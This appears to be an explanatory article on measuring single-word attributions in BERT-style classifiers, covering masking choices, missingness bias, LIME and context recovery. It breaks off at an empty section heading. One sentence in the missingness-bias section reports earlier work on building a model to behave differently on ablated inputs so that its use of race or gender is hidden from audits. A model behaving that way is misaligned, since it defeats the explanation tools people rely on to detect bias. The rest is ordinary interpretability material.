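# Measuring the Contribution of Single Words in Masked Language Model Classifiers

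## What does a masked language model classifier do with a word?

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides of them. The standard example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. Adding an output layer and training the network further on labelled examples turns it into a classifier, which can sort film reviews into positive and negative, or comments into toxic and harmless.

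A masked language model classifier returns a label and a probability. Neither shows which words mattered, so researchers compute attributions, which are numbers that measure how much each word contributed for or against the prediction. Most methods delete, hide or replace a word and compare the predictions before and after. A word's contribution is hard to measure this way because the rest of the text often reveals the missing word or contains the same evidence.

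### Why ask about one word?

Much of the interest in single words comes from hate-speech detection. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, trained BERT on posts from the social network Gab. One *New York Times* sentence that the resulting classifier labelled as hate speech said that, for many Africans, the most threatening ethnic hatred is "black against black". The researchers collected 12,500 *Times* articles containing group words such as "muslim", "black" and "homosexual", and assumed that none was hate speech. The classifier got 77.8% of them right on average over ten training runs, so it flagged more than one in five as hate speech.

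Kennedy and colleagues also tried deleting 25 such words from every training and test text. Accuracy on the *Times* articles rose to 89.8%, but on Gab posts the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 67.9 to 63.4. The group words therefore seem to cause errors on the *Times* articles but also to help with classifying Gab posts. Because this test compares two separately trained models, it can't show what a given classifier did with the word "black" in a given sentence, which is what an attribution is meant to measure.

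The problem also appears in models newer than the original BERT classifiers. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, reports a test in which HateBERT, a BERT model for hate speech, rated 31.16% of the examples toxic, although all of them were harmless. Group names can also lead a classifier to miss hate. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), swapping only the group name in hateful template sentences reversed the verdict for 10.5% of templates with the model Hy4 and 0.9% with MiniMax. Those are large language models, so the rates don't carry over to BERT, but BERT classifiers could make the same kind of error. Such errors can also distort evaluations of large models, because researchers use small classifiers to grade them. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measures toxicity as the share of a model's outputs that a classifier called Toxic-BERT labels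 toxic. If Toxic-BERT wrongly labels outputs toxic because they contain a group name, the graded model's toxicity score will be too high.

### Tokens and masked training

BERT processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. A common word is usually one token. "Flightless" becomes two, "flight" and "##less", where the two hash signs mark a continuation. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found that about 8% of the words in its data were split this way. A method that scores tokens needs a rule for combining the pieces' scores, and a method that hides words has to hide all the pieces together. BERT's own training could hide "##less" and leave "flight" visible.

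For that training, Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the token positions at random and had the network predict the original token at each. Take "my dog is hairy", with "hairy" selected:

- 80% of the time the mask token, written [MASK], replaces the word: "my dog is [MASK]".
- 10% of the time a random token replaces it: "my dog is apple".
- 10% of the time the word stays as it was.

In all three cases the right answer is "hairy". Multiplied out, 12% of all tokens become the mask token, 1.5% become random tokens, and 1.5% stay unchanged but still count as questions. If $M$ is the set of selected positions, $x_i$ the original token at position $i$ and $\tilde{x}$ the altered text, training adjusts the network's weights to reduce

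$$L = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \log P(x_i \mid \tilde{x}).$$

A prediction that gives "hairy" a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that gives it 0.01 adds 4.6.

The 80/10/10 split exists because the mask token does not occur in the texts that people later want to classify. Training with random and unchanged tokens means that the network can't rely on a visible word being correct and has to maintain a representation of every token in its context. The split reduces the mismatch between pretraining and classification but doesn't remove it. A classifier trained on ordinary labelled reviews has had no labelled examples containing the mask token, which is a problem when a researcher inserts one to measure a word's contribution. How well the network can recover the hidden word from its surroundings also affects every method based on masking.

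BERT had a second training task, predicting whether one passage follows another, which its successor RoBERTa and the later ModernBERT both dropped. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, trained ModernBERT on 2 trillion tokens, with 30% of them selected for masking. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, found that heavier masking hurts classification once training runs long enough. Their 150-million-parameter encoder averaged 89.5 on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, when trained with 6% masking, and 87.5 with 50%. Heavier masking improved retrieval, the search for relevant documents, so UltraBERT is trained on a mixture of texts with 5% and 50% masked. Because the encoders in use differ a good deal in how much masking they were trained with, a score obtained by masking may not mean the same thing in each.

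These networks are usually called encoders because they turn text into vectors (lists of numbers) and generally don't write text. They remain popular because they take little compute to run. Warner and colleagues mention using them to detect toxic prompts, and Park and colleagues mention using them to filter the training data of large language models. Older encoders are still in use. *Dynamically Acquiring Text Content to Enable the Classification of Lesser-known Entities* (2026) builds its classifiers on BERT, RoBERTa and Longformer, an encoder for long texts. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, compared attribution methods on BERT and ModernBERT. Other recent encoders include Ettin, NeoBERT and LFM2.5-Encoder.

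### Inside one layer

BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, has 12 layers and represents each token position by a vector of 768 numbers. The starting vector is the sum of three vectors, which represent the token, its position, and whether it belongs to the first or second passage of the input. Each layer then updates the vectors at all positions at once.

The exchange between positions happens in attention heads, of which BERT-base has 12 per layer and 144 in total. From the vector at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$, and turns the results into attention weights that sum to one. The head's output at position $i$ is the average of all the values under those weights:

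$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, which is 64 in BERT-base. If the query at "lacks" closely matches the key at "energy", the value from "energy" gets a large weight in the new vector at "lacks".

Next comes the residual connection. The layer adds the combined output of its heads to the vector that was already at the position, so the old content has a direct route upward. A normalization step rescales the sum. Then a feed-forward network, a small network that handles each position separately, transforms the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) compresses the layer into one line,

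$$H^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{FFN}\big(\mathrm{LN}(H^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{MHSA}(H^{(\ell-1)}))\big),$$

where $H^{(\ell)}$ holds the vectors after layer $\ell$, MHSA stands for the attention heads, LN for normalization and FFN for the feed-forward network. (The line leaves out a second residual sum and normalization, which BERT has around the feed-forward network.) Attention weights cover only one of these steps. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, accordingly analyse attention, residual connection and normalization as one block. Whether attention can explain a prediction at all is a dispute of its own.

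For speed, ModernBERT limits how tokens exchange information. Every third layer lets each token draw on the whole text, while the other layers restrict it to a window of 128 tokens around it.

### Where a word's influence goes

After a few rounds of this, the vector at the position of "energy" is no longer just about "energy". Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, put numbers on the mixing. They ran 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset through BERT-base and computed how strongly the vector at each position responds to a small change in each input token, using gradients. Dividing each response by the sum over all input tokens gives shares:

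$$c^{\ell}_{i,j} = \frac{\lVert \partial e^{\ell}_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e^{\ell}_j / \partial x_k \rVert},$$

where $x_i$ is the input vector of token $i$ and $e^{\ell}_j$ the vector at position $j$ after layer $\ell$. The median share of a token in the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, some other token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

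The last layer's vectors can still usually be matched to their original words, however. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from these vectors back to the input vectors, and the nearest match within the sentence was the right token 93% of the time. The vector for "energy" can therefore still identify the word even when most of what shapes the vector comes from elsewhere. The shares need some caution because they describe responses to very small changes, which may not predict the effect of removing a whole word, and because they come from BERT before any training as a classifier. There is little doubt, though, that information from different tokens mixes more and more across layers, and Abnar and Zuidema (2020) start from the same observation in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*.

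A word's influence is therefore spread across positions in the network. Erasing the vector at the word's position in layer eight leaves the information that other positions have already received from it, and also removes much information that came from other words. Removing the word from the input avoids both problems, but it can change every vector in the network.

### From a vector to a probability

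BERT places a special token, [CLS], in front of every text, and the classifier makes its prediction from that token's last-layer vector alone, using it as a summary of the whole text. Clark and colleagues found that BERT's attention from [CLS] in the last layer is very broad. In texts of at most 128 tokens, its entropy, a measure of spread, is 3.89 nats, about the same as if the attention were divided evenly over 49 tokens.

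The output layer multiplies the [CLS] vector by a table of weights with one row per label to produce one score per label. For two labels, BERT-base needs 1,536 new weights. The softmax function then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving probabilities that sum to one. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned the model by training the new weights and all the old ones together on the labelled examples. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, note that updating only the last few layers is often enough in practice.

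Their textbook illustrates the setup with a review fragment, "entirely predictable and lacks energy". Suppose the output layer gives it a score of 2 for negative and −1 for positive. The probability of the negative label is then

$$p = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{-1}} \approx 0.953.$$

Many attribution methods work with the log-odds of that probability instead, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. Here it is $\log(0.953/0.047) \approx 3$, which is exactly the difference between the two scores. (With three or more labels, the log-odds set one label against all the others together, and the shortcut no longer holds.)

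The size of a word's effect depends on whether it is measured in probability or log-odds. If deleting a word lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.95, the log-odds fall by 1.65. If deleting a word from another text lowers the probability by the same four points, from 0.52 to 0.48, the log-odds fall by only 0.16. Fine-tuned classifiers are often close to certain, so deleting a word may barely change the probability but clearly change the log-odds.

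### Two tasks that recur

Most experiments on word attribution use a few public datasets, two of them especially often. One is SST-2, in which a model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, for which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues gathered sentiment labels for 215,154 phrases in 11,855 sentences. BERT-base classifies 93.5% of the SST-2 test sentences correctly.

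Reviews tend to contain redundancy, meaning that the same evidence appears in more than one part of the text. In "entirely predictable and lacks energy", both "predictable" and "lacks energy" are criticisms of the film. The fragment is still plainly negative without "predictable", so deleting the word might barely change the probability even if the classifier had relied on it.

The other dataset is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). It contains 570,152 pairs of sentences. The first sentence of a pair, the premise, is usually a photo caption. Crowd workers who could not see the photo wrote the second, the hypothesis, to be definitely true given the caption (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). The labels are fairly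 reliable. Bowman and colleagues had other workers check about a tenth of the pairs, and individual judgments matched the consensus label 89% of the time. A classifier receives both sentences as one sequence with a separator token between them.

One of the contradictions pairs "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" with "A man is driving down a lonely road". Much of the conflict is between "crowd" and "lonely", and neither word would be evidence of a contradiction without the other.

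## What is measured when a word is deleted or masked?

The most direct way to find out what a word contributes to a prediction is to take it out and run the classifier again. Researchers call this leave-one-out, or occlusion. Write $f(x)$ for the probability that the classifier gives its predicted label on the text $x$, and $x_{-i}$ for the text without word $i$. The word's attribution is

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i}).$$

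For "entirely predictable and lacks energy", the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the classifier on the whole fragment. In the earlier example, the negative label got a probability of 0.953.
2. Remove "entirely", run the classifier again, and subtract the new probability of the negative label from 0.953.
3. Put "entirely" back and do the same for each of the other words.
4. Rank the words by their scores.

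If the probability without "predictable" is 0.93, then "predictable" scores 0.023. A positive score means the word raised the probability of the label in this text, and a negative score means the word lowered it. The score always uses the probability of "negative", even if removing a word makes the classifier switch to "positive".

Leave-one-out takes $n+1$ runs of the classifier for a text of $n$ words and does not require access to the network's internals. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose it in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* because companies often reach their classifiers only through an interface that returns probabilities.

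The log-odds form is

$$a_i = \log\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)} - \log\frac{f(x_{-i})}{1-f(x_{-i})},$$

which gives "predictable" a score of about 0.4. Within one text, both forms rank the words in the same order, but they can disagree about words from different texts. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, use the log-odds form with base-2 logarithms, which makes every score 1.44 times as large.

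### Erasure before BERT

The method became standard in language processing after Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied it to recurrent networks, an older design that processes a text one word at a time. They erased whole words, and also single numbers inside a word's vector, which they set to zero. Their score is a relative change. If $S(x)$ is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label, then

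$$I_i = \frac{S(x_{-i}) - S(x)}{S(x)}.$$

(The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would reverse the sign of every reported score.) They averaged the score over all test sentences containing the word. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in their best network and 3.3 in their simplest one. Scores can get this large because of the division by $S(x)$. If removing a word lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.35, then $S$ rises from 0.010 to 1.05 and the score is about 103, while the plain difference in probability is 0.64. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues divide in this way.

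Li and colleagues also scored words against the correct label, whereas later work mostly uses the predicted one. Using the correct label is helpful for studying errors. For example, "Skip work to see it at the first opportunity" is praise, but "skip" scored −0.83, meaning that the network did better without the word. The predicted label, however, is the natural choice for explaining why a classifier gave its answer.

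### What goes in the gap

The formula doesn't specify what $x_{-i}$ is. Something has to happen at the place where the word stood, and there are several options in common use. Here they are with "predictable" removed:

| Removal | What the classifier receives | Length and word positions | Did its training include such inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | entirely and lacks energy | One word shorter, and later words move up | Familiar words, but often in ungrammatical sequences |
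| Zero vector | a vector of zeros in place of the word's own | Unchanged | No |
| [PAD] | entirely [PAD] and lacks energy | Unchanged | Only as filler after the end of a text |
| [UNK] | entirely [UNK] and lacks energy | Unchanged | Rarely, for characters that the vocabulary lacks |
| [MASK] | entirely [MASK] and lacks energy | Unchanged | In pretraining, but not in training on labelled texts |

The [PAD] token brings short texts up to the length of the others in a batch, and the network normally ignores it. The token has a learned vector of its own, so inserting it is different from inserting the zero vector. The two are easy to confuse. Kim and colleagues call their [PAD] replacement "zero erasure" because [PAD] is token number zero in BERT's vocabulary.

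Unlike the other methods, deleting a word also changes BERT's input at every later position, because the later tokens shift and BERT adds a position vector to each token. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022) gives an example in which the attention from "metric" to "amazing" was 0.07 in the original sentence. Deleting "is" raised it to 0.12 because the two words became neighbours, while replacing "is" with [UNK] raised it only to 0.08. This is one example, and a change in attention may not change the prediction. Still, a leave-one-out score for "is" based on deletion would include any effect of moving the other words closer together.

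### The out-of-distribution objection

A text with a word deleted or masked may be unlike anything the classifier was trained on, whatever replaces the word. The classifier's output on such an out-of-distribution input may be unreliable.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with the review "It's also, clearly, great fun." The original has a positive probability of 0.979, and replacing the second comma with [PAD] lowers it to 0.890. Leave-one-out therefore gives the comma a score of 0.089, or 2.5 in base-2 log-odds, although a comma carries no sentiment. Replacing the comma with the word "a" gives a probability of 0.977, so losing the comma can't explain much of the drop, and [PAD] itself is the likelier cause. Neural networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, so a strange symbol can lower the probability in any position and inflate the scores of unimportant words. In other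 examples from the paper, [PAD] replacement gave high scores to punctuation and to the word "to".

Deleting a word can make a text unnatural, even though it doesn't insert an unusual symbol. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical classifier that judges every natural text correctly but gives the opposite answer whenever a text has no verb. Deleting "was" from "The food was nice" reverses the prediction, so "was" gets a very high score. That score reflects how the classifier handles broken sentences, which is not what a user wants to know.

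Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that if replacing a word changes a trained model's prediction, there is no ambiguity about the cause, because the replacement did change the prediction. They are rejecting a common version of the objection to deleting or masking words, which holds that nobody can tell whether the prediction changed because information was missing or because the input was strange. They reply that a model familiar with the altered text would be a different model, with different training.

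They object instead that the scores depend on things people don't expect them to depend on. Suppose that BERT learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, and a researcher then explains its predictions by masking. Every word becomes the same input, a lone [MASK], which never occurred among the labelled examples. For example, one training run might happen to give that input a positive probability of 0.7, so a word rated 0.95 would score 0.25. Another run with different random starting weights might give it 0.3, so the same word would score 0.65, even though both classifiers rate the word itself identically.

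This version is harder to dismiss because it applies even if the score correctly describes the trained model. But the one-word text is an extreme case. In a long review, a single [MASK] leaves most of the evidence in place, so the random part of the score should usually be smaller.

### The dispute over the mask token

Kim and colleagues left [MASK] out of their experiments. It never appears while the classifier trains on labelled texts, so they think it will "obviously" cause the same problem as [PAD]. Mylonas and colleagues also reject [MASK], but because BERT has learned to replace masks with words that fit the context. They therefore expect masking to remove only part of a word's influence and make its score too low. They use [UNK] instead, which they expect to remove the word's influence with little effect on the surrounding text.

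These objections imply errors in opposite directions, and each could be right about different words. Masking a comma might lower the classifier's confidence, while masking an easily guessed adjective might hide its contribution. But neither argument came with a measurement of [MASK]. Kim and colleagues excluded it, and the attention example from Mylonas and colleagues compares only deletion and [UNK].

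Hase and colleagues measured how the method of removing tokens affects a classifier's accuracy. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets, SST-2 and SNLI, and removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from the test texts. Every method removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the method. Accuracy was highest with two methods, replacing the tokens with [MASK] and blocking the network's attention to them. On SST-2, BERT was up to 10.45 percentage points less accurate with zero vectors than with [MASK]. RoBERTa was up to 4.72 points less accurate with deletion than with blocked attention. Averaging over likely replacement words was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best method. The comparison didn't include [UNK] or [PAD].

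This is decent evidence against the view that [MASK] is plainly unsuitable. Hase and colleagues treat high accuracy as a sign that the altered inputs are less foreign to the model, but accuracy would also stay high if the removal were incomplete because the classifier could infer the masked words from the rest of the text. The result therefore doesn't answer Mylonas and colleagues. Removing a fifth or more of the tokens also changes the input much more than removing one word does.

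The choice of method may matter less for conclusions about many texts than for a single score. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022), a study of hate-speech detection, first replaced words with ones that a language model generated, then repeated the experiment with [MASK] in the same positions. The values changed but the overall trends didn't. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deletion, blocked attention and [MASK]. Averaging makes the results less dependent on any one method, but it doesn't help if all the methods err in the same direction.

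### Missingness bias

Removing words can also push a classifier toward a particular label. Jain, Salman and colleagues named this problem in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), a study of image classifiers. When they blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, a classifier labeled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts were covered. The pattern of black squares seemed to determine the label more than the visible parts of the photograph did.

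Jain and colleagues' view that text doesn't have this difficulty, since "we can easily remove words from sentences", looks too optimistic for BERT. Deleting a word shifts the positions of the words after it. Their remedy for images was to drop the covered patches from a transformer's input, which leaves every other patch with its original position.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the usual measure. Take a set of clean texts and record the share $p_c$ to which the classifier assigns each label $c$. Then ablate the texts, which means removing each word independently with some fixed probability, and record the new shares $q_c$. Missingness bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

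$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

The bias is zero when the classifier assigns each label to the same share of clean and ablated reviews. If it labels 50% of the clean reviews negative and 80% of the ablated ones, the bias is $0.8\log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2\log(0.2/0.5) \approx 0.19$.

A classifier with this lean toward "negative" would produce misleading word scores. In a positive review, removing any word would tend to lower the probability of the positive label, so every word would seem to support it. In a negative review, removing a word would tend to raise the probability of the negative label, so words that support that label would score too low.

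The measured bias can be zero even when ablation causes errors. If ablation makes the classifier mislabel 100 positive reviews as negative and 100 negative reviews as positive, the share of each predicted label stays the same. A shift in these shares can also be correct. In SNLI, removing words from the premise often removes the grounds for calling the hypothesis true or false, so a good classifier should answer "neutral" more often.

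Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is missing, which suggests that it is a smaller problem when only one word is removed. Their language experiments used Llama-3.1, a large language model, on medical exam questions, so they don't establish how large the bias is in BERT classifiers. They also cite earlier work on how a developer can hide a model's use of race or gender by building it to behave differently on ablated inputs.

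### LIME and the removal of many words

Leave-one-out can miss the contribution of words that are redundant with each other. Suppose a classifier gives "entirely predictable and lacks energy" a 0.95 probability of being negative as long as either "predictable" or "lacks" is present, and 0.5 when both are gone. Removing either word alone changes nothing, so both score zero, even though removing them together lowers the probability by 0.45.

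LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced as a way to explain any classifier, removes many words at once. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how the standard software does it. For a text with $d$ different words:

1. Draw a number $s$ between 1 and $d$, with every number equally likely.
2. Choose $s$ of the words at random and delete every occurrence of each. If "good" appears ten times, all ten go.
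3. Run the classifier on what is left and record its probability $y$ for the label.
4. Repeat this, 5,000 times by default.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts $y$ from which words were present. The coefficient of each word is its score.

The fit gives more weight to texts that are closer to the original. If $z_k$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which words are present in sample $k$ (with an extra entry fixed at one for the intercept), LIME chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimize

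$$\sum_k \pi_k\,(y_k - \beta \cdot z_k)^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2, \qquad \pi_k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s_k/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

The $\lambda$ term penalizes large coefficients and has little effect at the default settings. The bandwidth $\nu$, by default 0.25, controls how quickly the weight falls as more words are removed. In the example with "predictable" and "lacks", the samples without either word have lower probabilities, so both words get positive coefficients.

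A drawback of LIME is that it relies heavily on texts with many words missing. In a text of 20 different words, only one sample in 20 has exactly one word removed, and the average sample has about half its words removed. At the default bandwidth, a sample missing half its words still has a weight of 0.50, compared with 0.995 for a sample missing one word. A large part of each score therefore comes from predictions on fragments that nobody would write.

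Rychener and colleagues measured how far removing words or sentences moves a text's representation in BERT. They took 10,000 Wikipedia passages, removed either one random sentence or as many words scattered through the passage, and compared the [CLS] vectors with those of the original passages. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of vectors has to move to match the other, was 4.1 after removing sentences and 8.6 after removing words. In a second test, a simple classifier could tell the altered vectors from the originals much more reliably when only five words were missing than when a sentence was. This held for four encoders and for text from Wikipedia, Amazon, Reddit and the *New York Times*. These experiments show that the vectors change, but not that predictions go wrong. Rychener and colleagues think that removing words may be the better choice for short texts such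 as tweets.

LIME's scores also depend on chance and on its settings. Passages in the question-answering dataset that Rychener and colleagues used average 138 words, which allows about $2.8 \times 10^{41}$ combinations of missing words, and LIME tries a few thousand. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the scores settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows, but their proof requires a number of samples that rises with the ninth power of $d$. They also found that the bandwidth can change the sign of a score. In one of their examples, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

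Zhang and colleagues compared the stability of LIME and leave-one-out on 180 cases from SST-2 with a BERT classifier. They altered each text with changes such as typos, missing words and reordering, and checked whether the top-scoring word stayed the same. It changed in 74.4% of cases with LIME and in 58.9% with leave-one-out. Some of these shifts in the top word are legitimate, since the alterations can damage or delete the word itself, but the texts were the same for both methods. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that LIME remains popular despite its instability across repeated runs, partly because it works with any model.

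### A positive word with a negative score

The score can be easy to misread even when the text still reads fairly naturally after the removal. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "interesting" in a sentence that contains "not interesting". Removing "interesting" makes the sentence less negative, so the word gets a negative score on a scale of positive sentiment.

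Some made-up numbers show how this works. Let the positive probability of "The film is not interesting" be 0.05.

- Without "interesting", the text is "The film is not", with a probability of 0.30. The score of "interesting" is 0.05 − 0.30 = −0.25.
- Without "not", the text is "The film is interesting", with a probability of 0.95. The score of "not" is −0.90.
- Without both, the text is "The film is", with a probability of 0.50. The score of the phrase is −0.45.

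The score of −0.25 is correct, because "interesting" makes this sentence more negative when it follows "not". But the score does not show that the classifier has learned to treat "interesting" as a negative word, since adding it to "The film is" raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.95. The two single-word scores add up to −1.15, compared with −0.45 for the phrase, because each of them includes the effect of combining the two words.

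A positive word in a negative review can also count as evidence that the review is positive. Li and colleagues report a review saying that the "best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film" is to lower one's expectations. Their network was better at recognizing this review as negative without the word "best", so the word had counted as evidence for a positive review. In Jin and colleagues' example, by contrast, "interesting" counted as evidence for a negative one.

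## How much of a masked word can the model recover from its context?

A word that matters can get a low masking score for two reasons. The model may infer the hidden word from the rest of the text (recovery), so masking doesn't remove the information. Or other words may carry the same evidence (redundancy), so the classifier still has enough to go on after masking removes the word's information.

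### Telling the two apart

Leave-one-out undercounts redundant words even when each has a small effect of its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives "The film is dull and lifeless" a 0.98 probability of being negative. Deleting either adjective lowers the probability to 0.95, so each has a leave-one-out score of 0.03. Deleting the other as well lowers it by a further 0.55, to 0.40, for a total drop of 0.58. Using log-odds doesn't solve the problem, since the two single scores add up to 1.9 and the joint effect is 4.3.

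Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, criticize leave-one-out because masking one token may make another more important. One response is to use Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many combinations of the other words.

In "The film is a breath of fresh air", the praise depends on "fresh", but almost any reader could fill in the missing word in "a breath of [MASK] air". A classifier that can do the same may still rate the masked sentence as positive.

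A simple test uses the fact that a model has no gap to fill when another word is visibly in the way:

1. Run the classifier on the original text.
2. Mask the word and run the classifier again.
3. Put a visible word in the same place that fits the grammar but says nothing about the label, and run it a third time.

If the prediction survives masking but not the substitution, the likely explanation is recovery. If it survives both, the rest of the text is enough without the word. These invented results show the two patterns:

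| Text | Original | Word masked | Neutral word instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film is a breath of **fresh** air | 0.97 positive | 0.96 | 0.60 with "night" |
| The film is **dull** and lifeless | 0.98 negative | 0.95 | 0.95 with "short" |

The difference between the last two columns is a rough estimate of how much recovery supports the prediction, 0.36 for "fresh" and zero for "dull". It is rough because few words are perfectly neutral, so a researcher should average over several substitutes. The mask token can also lower the classifier's confidence because it is unusual, which would make recovery look smaller than it is. If the prediction holds after both masking and substitution, the word may be redundant or may never have mattered. To tell which, the researcher has to remove the suspected duplicates too, as with "dull" and "lifeless".

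Many texts will show both effects. For example, "lifeless" is evidence of a negative review, and it also makes a negative adjective more likely in the gap before it.

### How often BERT guesses the word

The model can recover a hidden word only if the context makes that word, or something close to it, fairly probable. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) hid one word at a time and measured how often BERT's most probable replacement was the original. They used texts from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST); e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people highlighted the important words; and MultiRC, a set of questions about paragraphs.

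| | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 20 | 24 | 299 |
| Correct guesses, all tokens | 48.9% | 59.4% | 64.8% |
| Correct guesses, tokens that people marked as important | 41.3% | 42.7% | 68.6% |
| Average likelihood of a correct guess | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The likelihoods in the last row cover only correct guesses. Multiplying them by the success rates shows that BERT gave the original token an average probability of at least 0.40 on SST, 0.48 on e-SNLI and 0.55 on MultiRC.

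One e-SNLI caption reads "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff". When the words are masked one at a time, BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, "air" 0.9877 and "balloons" 0.9628. Most of the remaining probability for "balloons" goes to "balloon". Masking any one of the three words therefore hides almost no information. To remove the balloons from the caption, a researcher has to mask the whole phrase, and even then "takeoff" suggests some kind of aircraft.

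Pham and colleagues attribute the higher rate on MultiRC to its longer texts, which give BERT more context. Length can't explain much of the gap between SST and e-SNLI, though. Repetition may explain much of it, because the two sentences in an e-SNLI pair often share words. In one pair, both sentences mention "John Deere equipment" and "two farmers", and BERT gives a masked "John" in the second sentence a probability of 0.9995. A repeated word is easy to recover and often redundant.

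The rates for all tokens probably overstate how often BERT can recover the words that matter. They include words like "of" in "in front of a large crowd", which BERT predicts with near certainty but which rarely decide a label. For the words that annotators highlighted, the rate is 17 points lower on e-SNLI and 8 points lower on SST. MultiRC is less informative here because its annotators marked whole sentences, including function words. BERT can still guess about two in five of the highlighted words exactly.

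On the other hand, counting only exact matches leaves out some guesses that would be good enough for a classifier. If the hidden word is "dull" and BERT's best guess is "boring", the guess counts as wrong although it has the same sentiment. So the share of important words whose contribution can be recovered from context could be well above 40%. A study of sentiment would do better to count how often the guess has the right polarity.

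Pham and colleagues also give indirect evidence on redundancy. Deleting a single token lowered their classifiers' accuracy by 3.5 points on SST, 4.9 on e-SNLI and 1.1 on MultiRC. Deletion leaves no mask to fill in, so the recovery described above is unlikely to explain why these drops are so small. Many of the deleted tokens were surely unimportant, but that can't be the only reason, because LIME's samples, which lack about half their tokens, lowered accuracy on SST by only 16.4 points, from 87.8% to about 71%. Much of the evidence in these reviews must appear more than once.

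### How much context the guess depends on

It might seem that masking a few neighbours along with the target would prevent recovery. Lai, Lalwani and Zhang (2020), in *Context Analysis for Pre-trained Masked Language Models*, found that it usually takes more than that. They trained their own BERT and used nearly 13,000 English sentences, making each word the target in turn. With the target masked, they ran two procedures on the remaining words:

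- **Context in use.** They masked whichever word changed the target's probability least, then the next, and stopped once the negative log of that probability had risen by 0.2. On average, about 75% of the sentence was still visible at that point.
- **Essential context.** They masked whichever word lowered the target's probability most, and continued until BERT did no better than with every word masked. This took about 35% of the context.

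The 75% figure depends on a strict threshold. A rise of 0.2 means the target's probability has fallen by only 18%, for example from 0.50 to 0.41, which means many of the words "in use" contribute little. The 35% figure is more relevant to recovery. In a 20-word sentence, it means masking about seven of the other words before the context stops helping. The paper's example is a sentence saying that many people think cotton is the most comfortable fabric to wear in hot weather. When "fabric" is masked, "cotton" and "wear" are the essential context.

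Essential words are on average 6.3 positions from the target, compared with 9.4 for all context words, so nearby words matter most. But masking a third of a review to hide one adjective would also remove much of the other evidence about the label and leave the classifier with a very unusual text. Masking more words to prevent recovery therefore makes it harder to separate the word's own contribution from redundancy and out-of-distribution effects.

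### Leakage between word pieces

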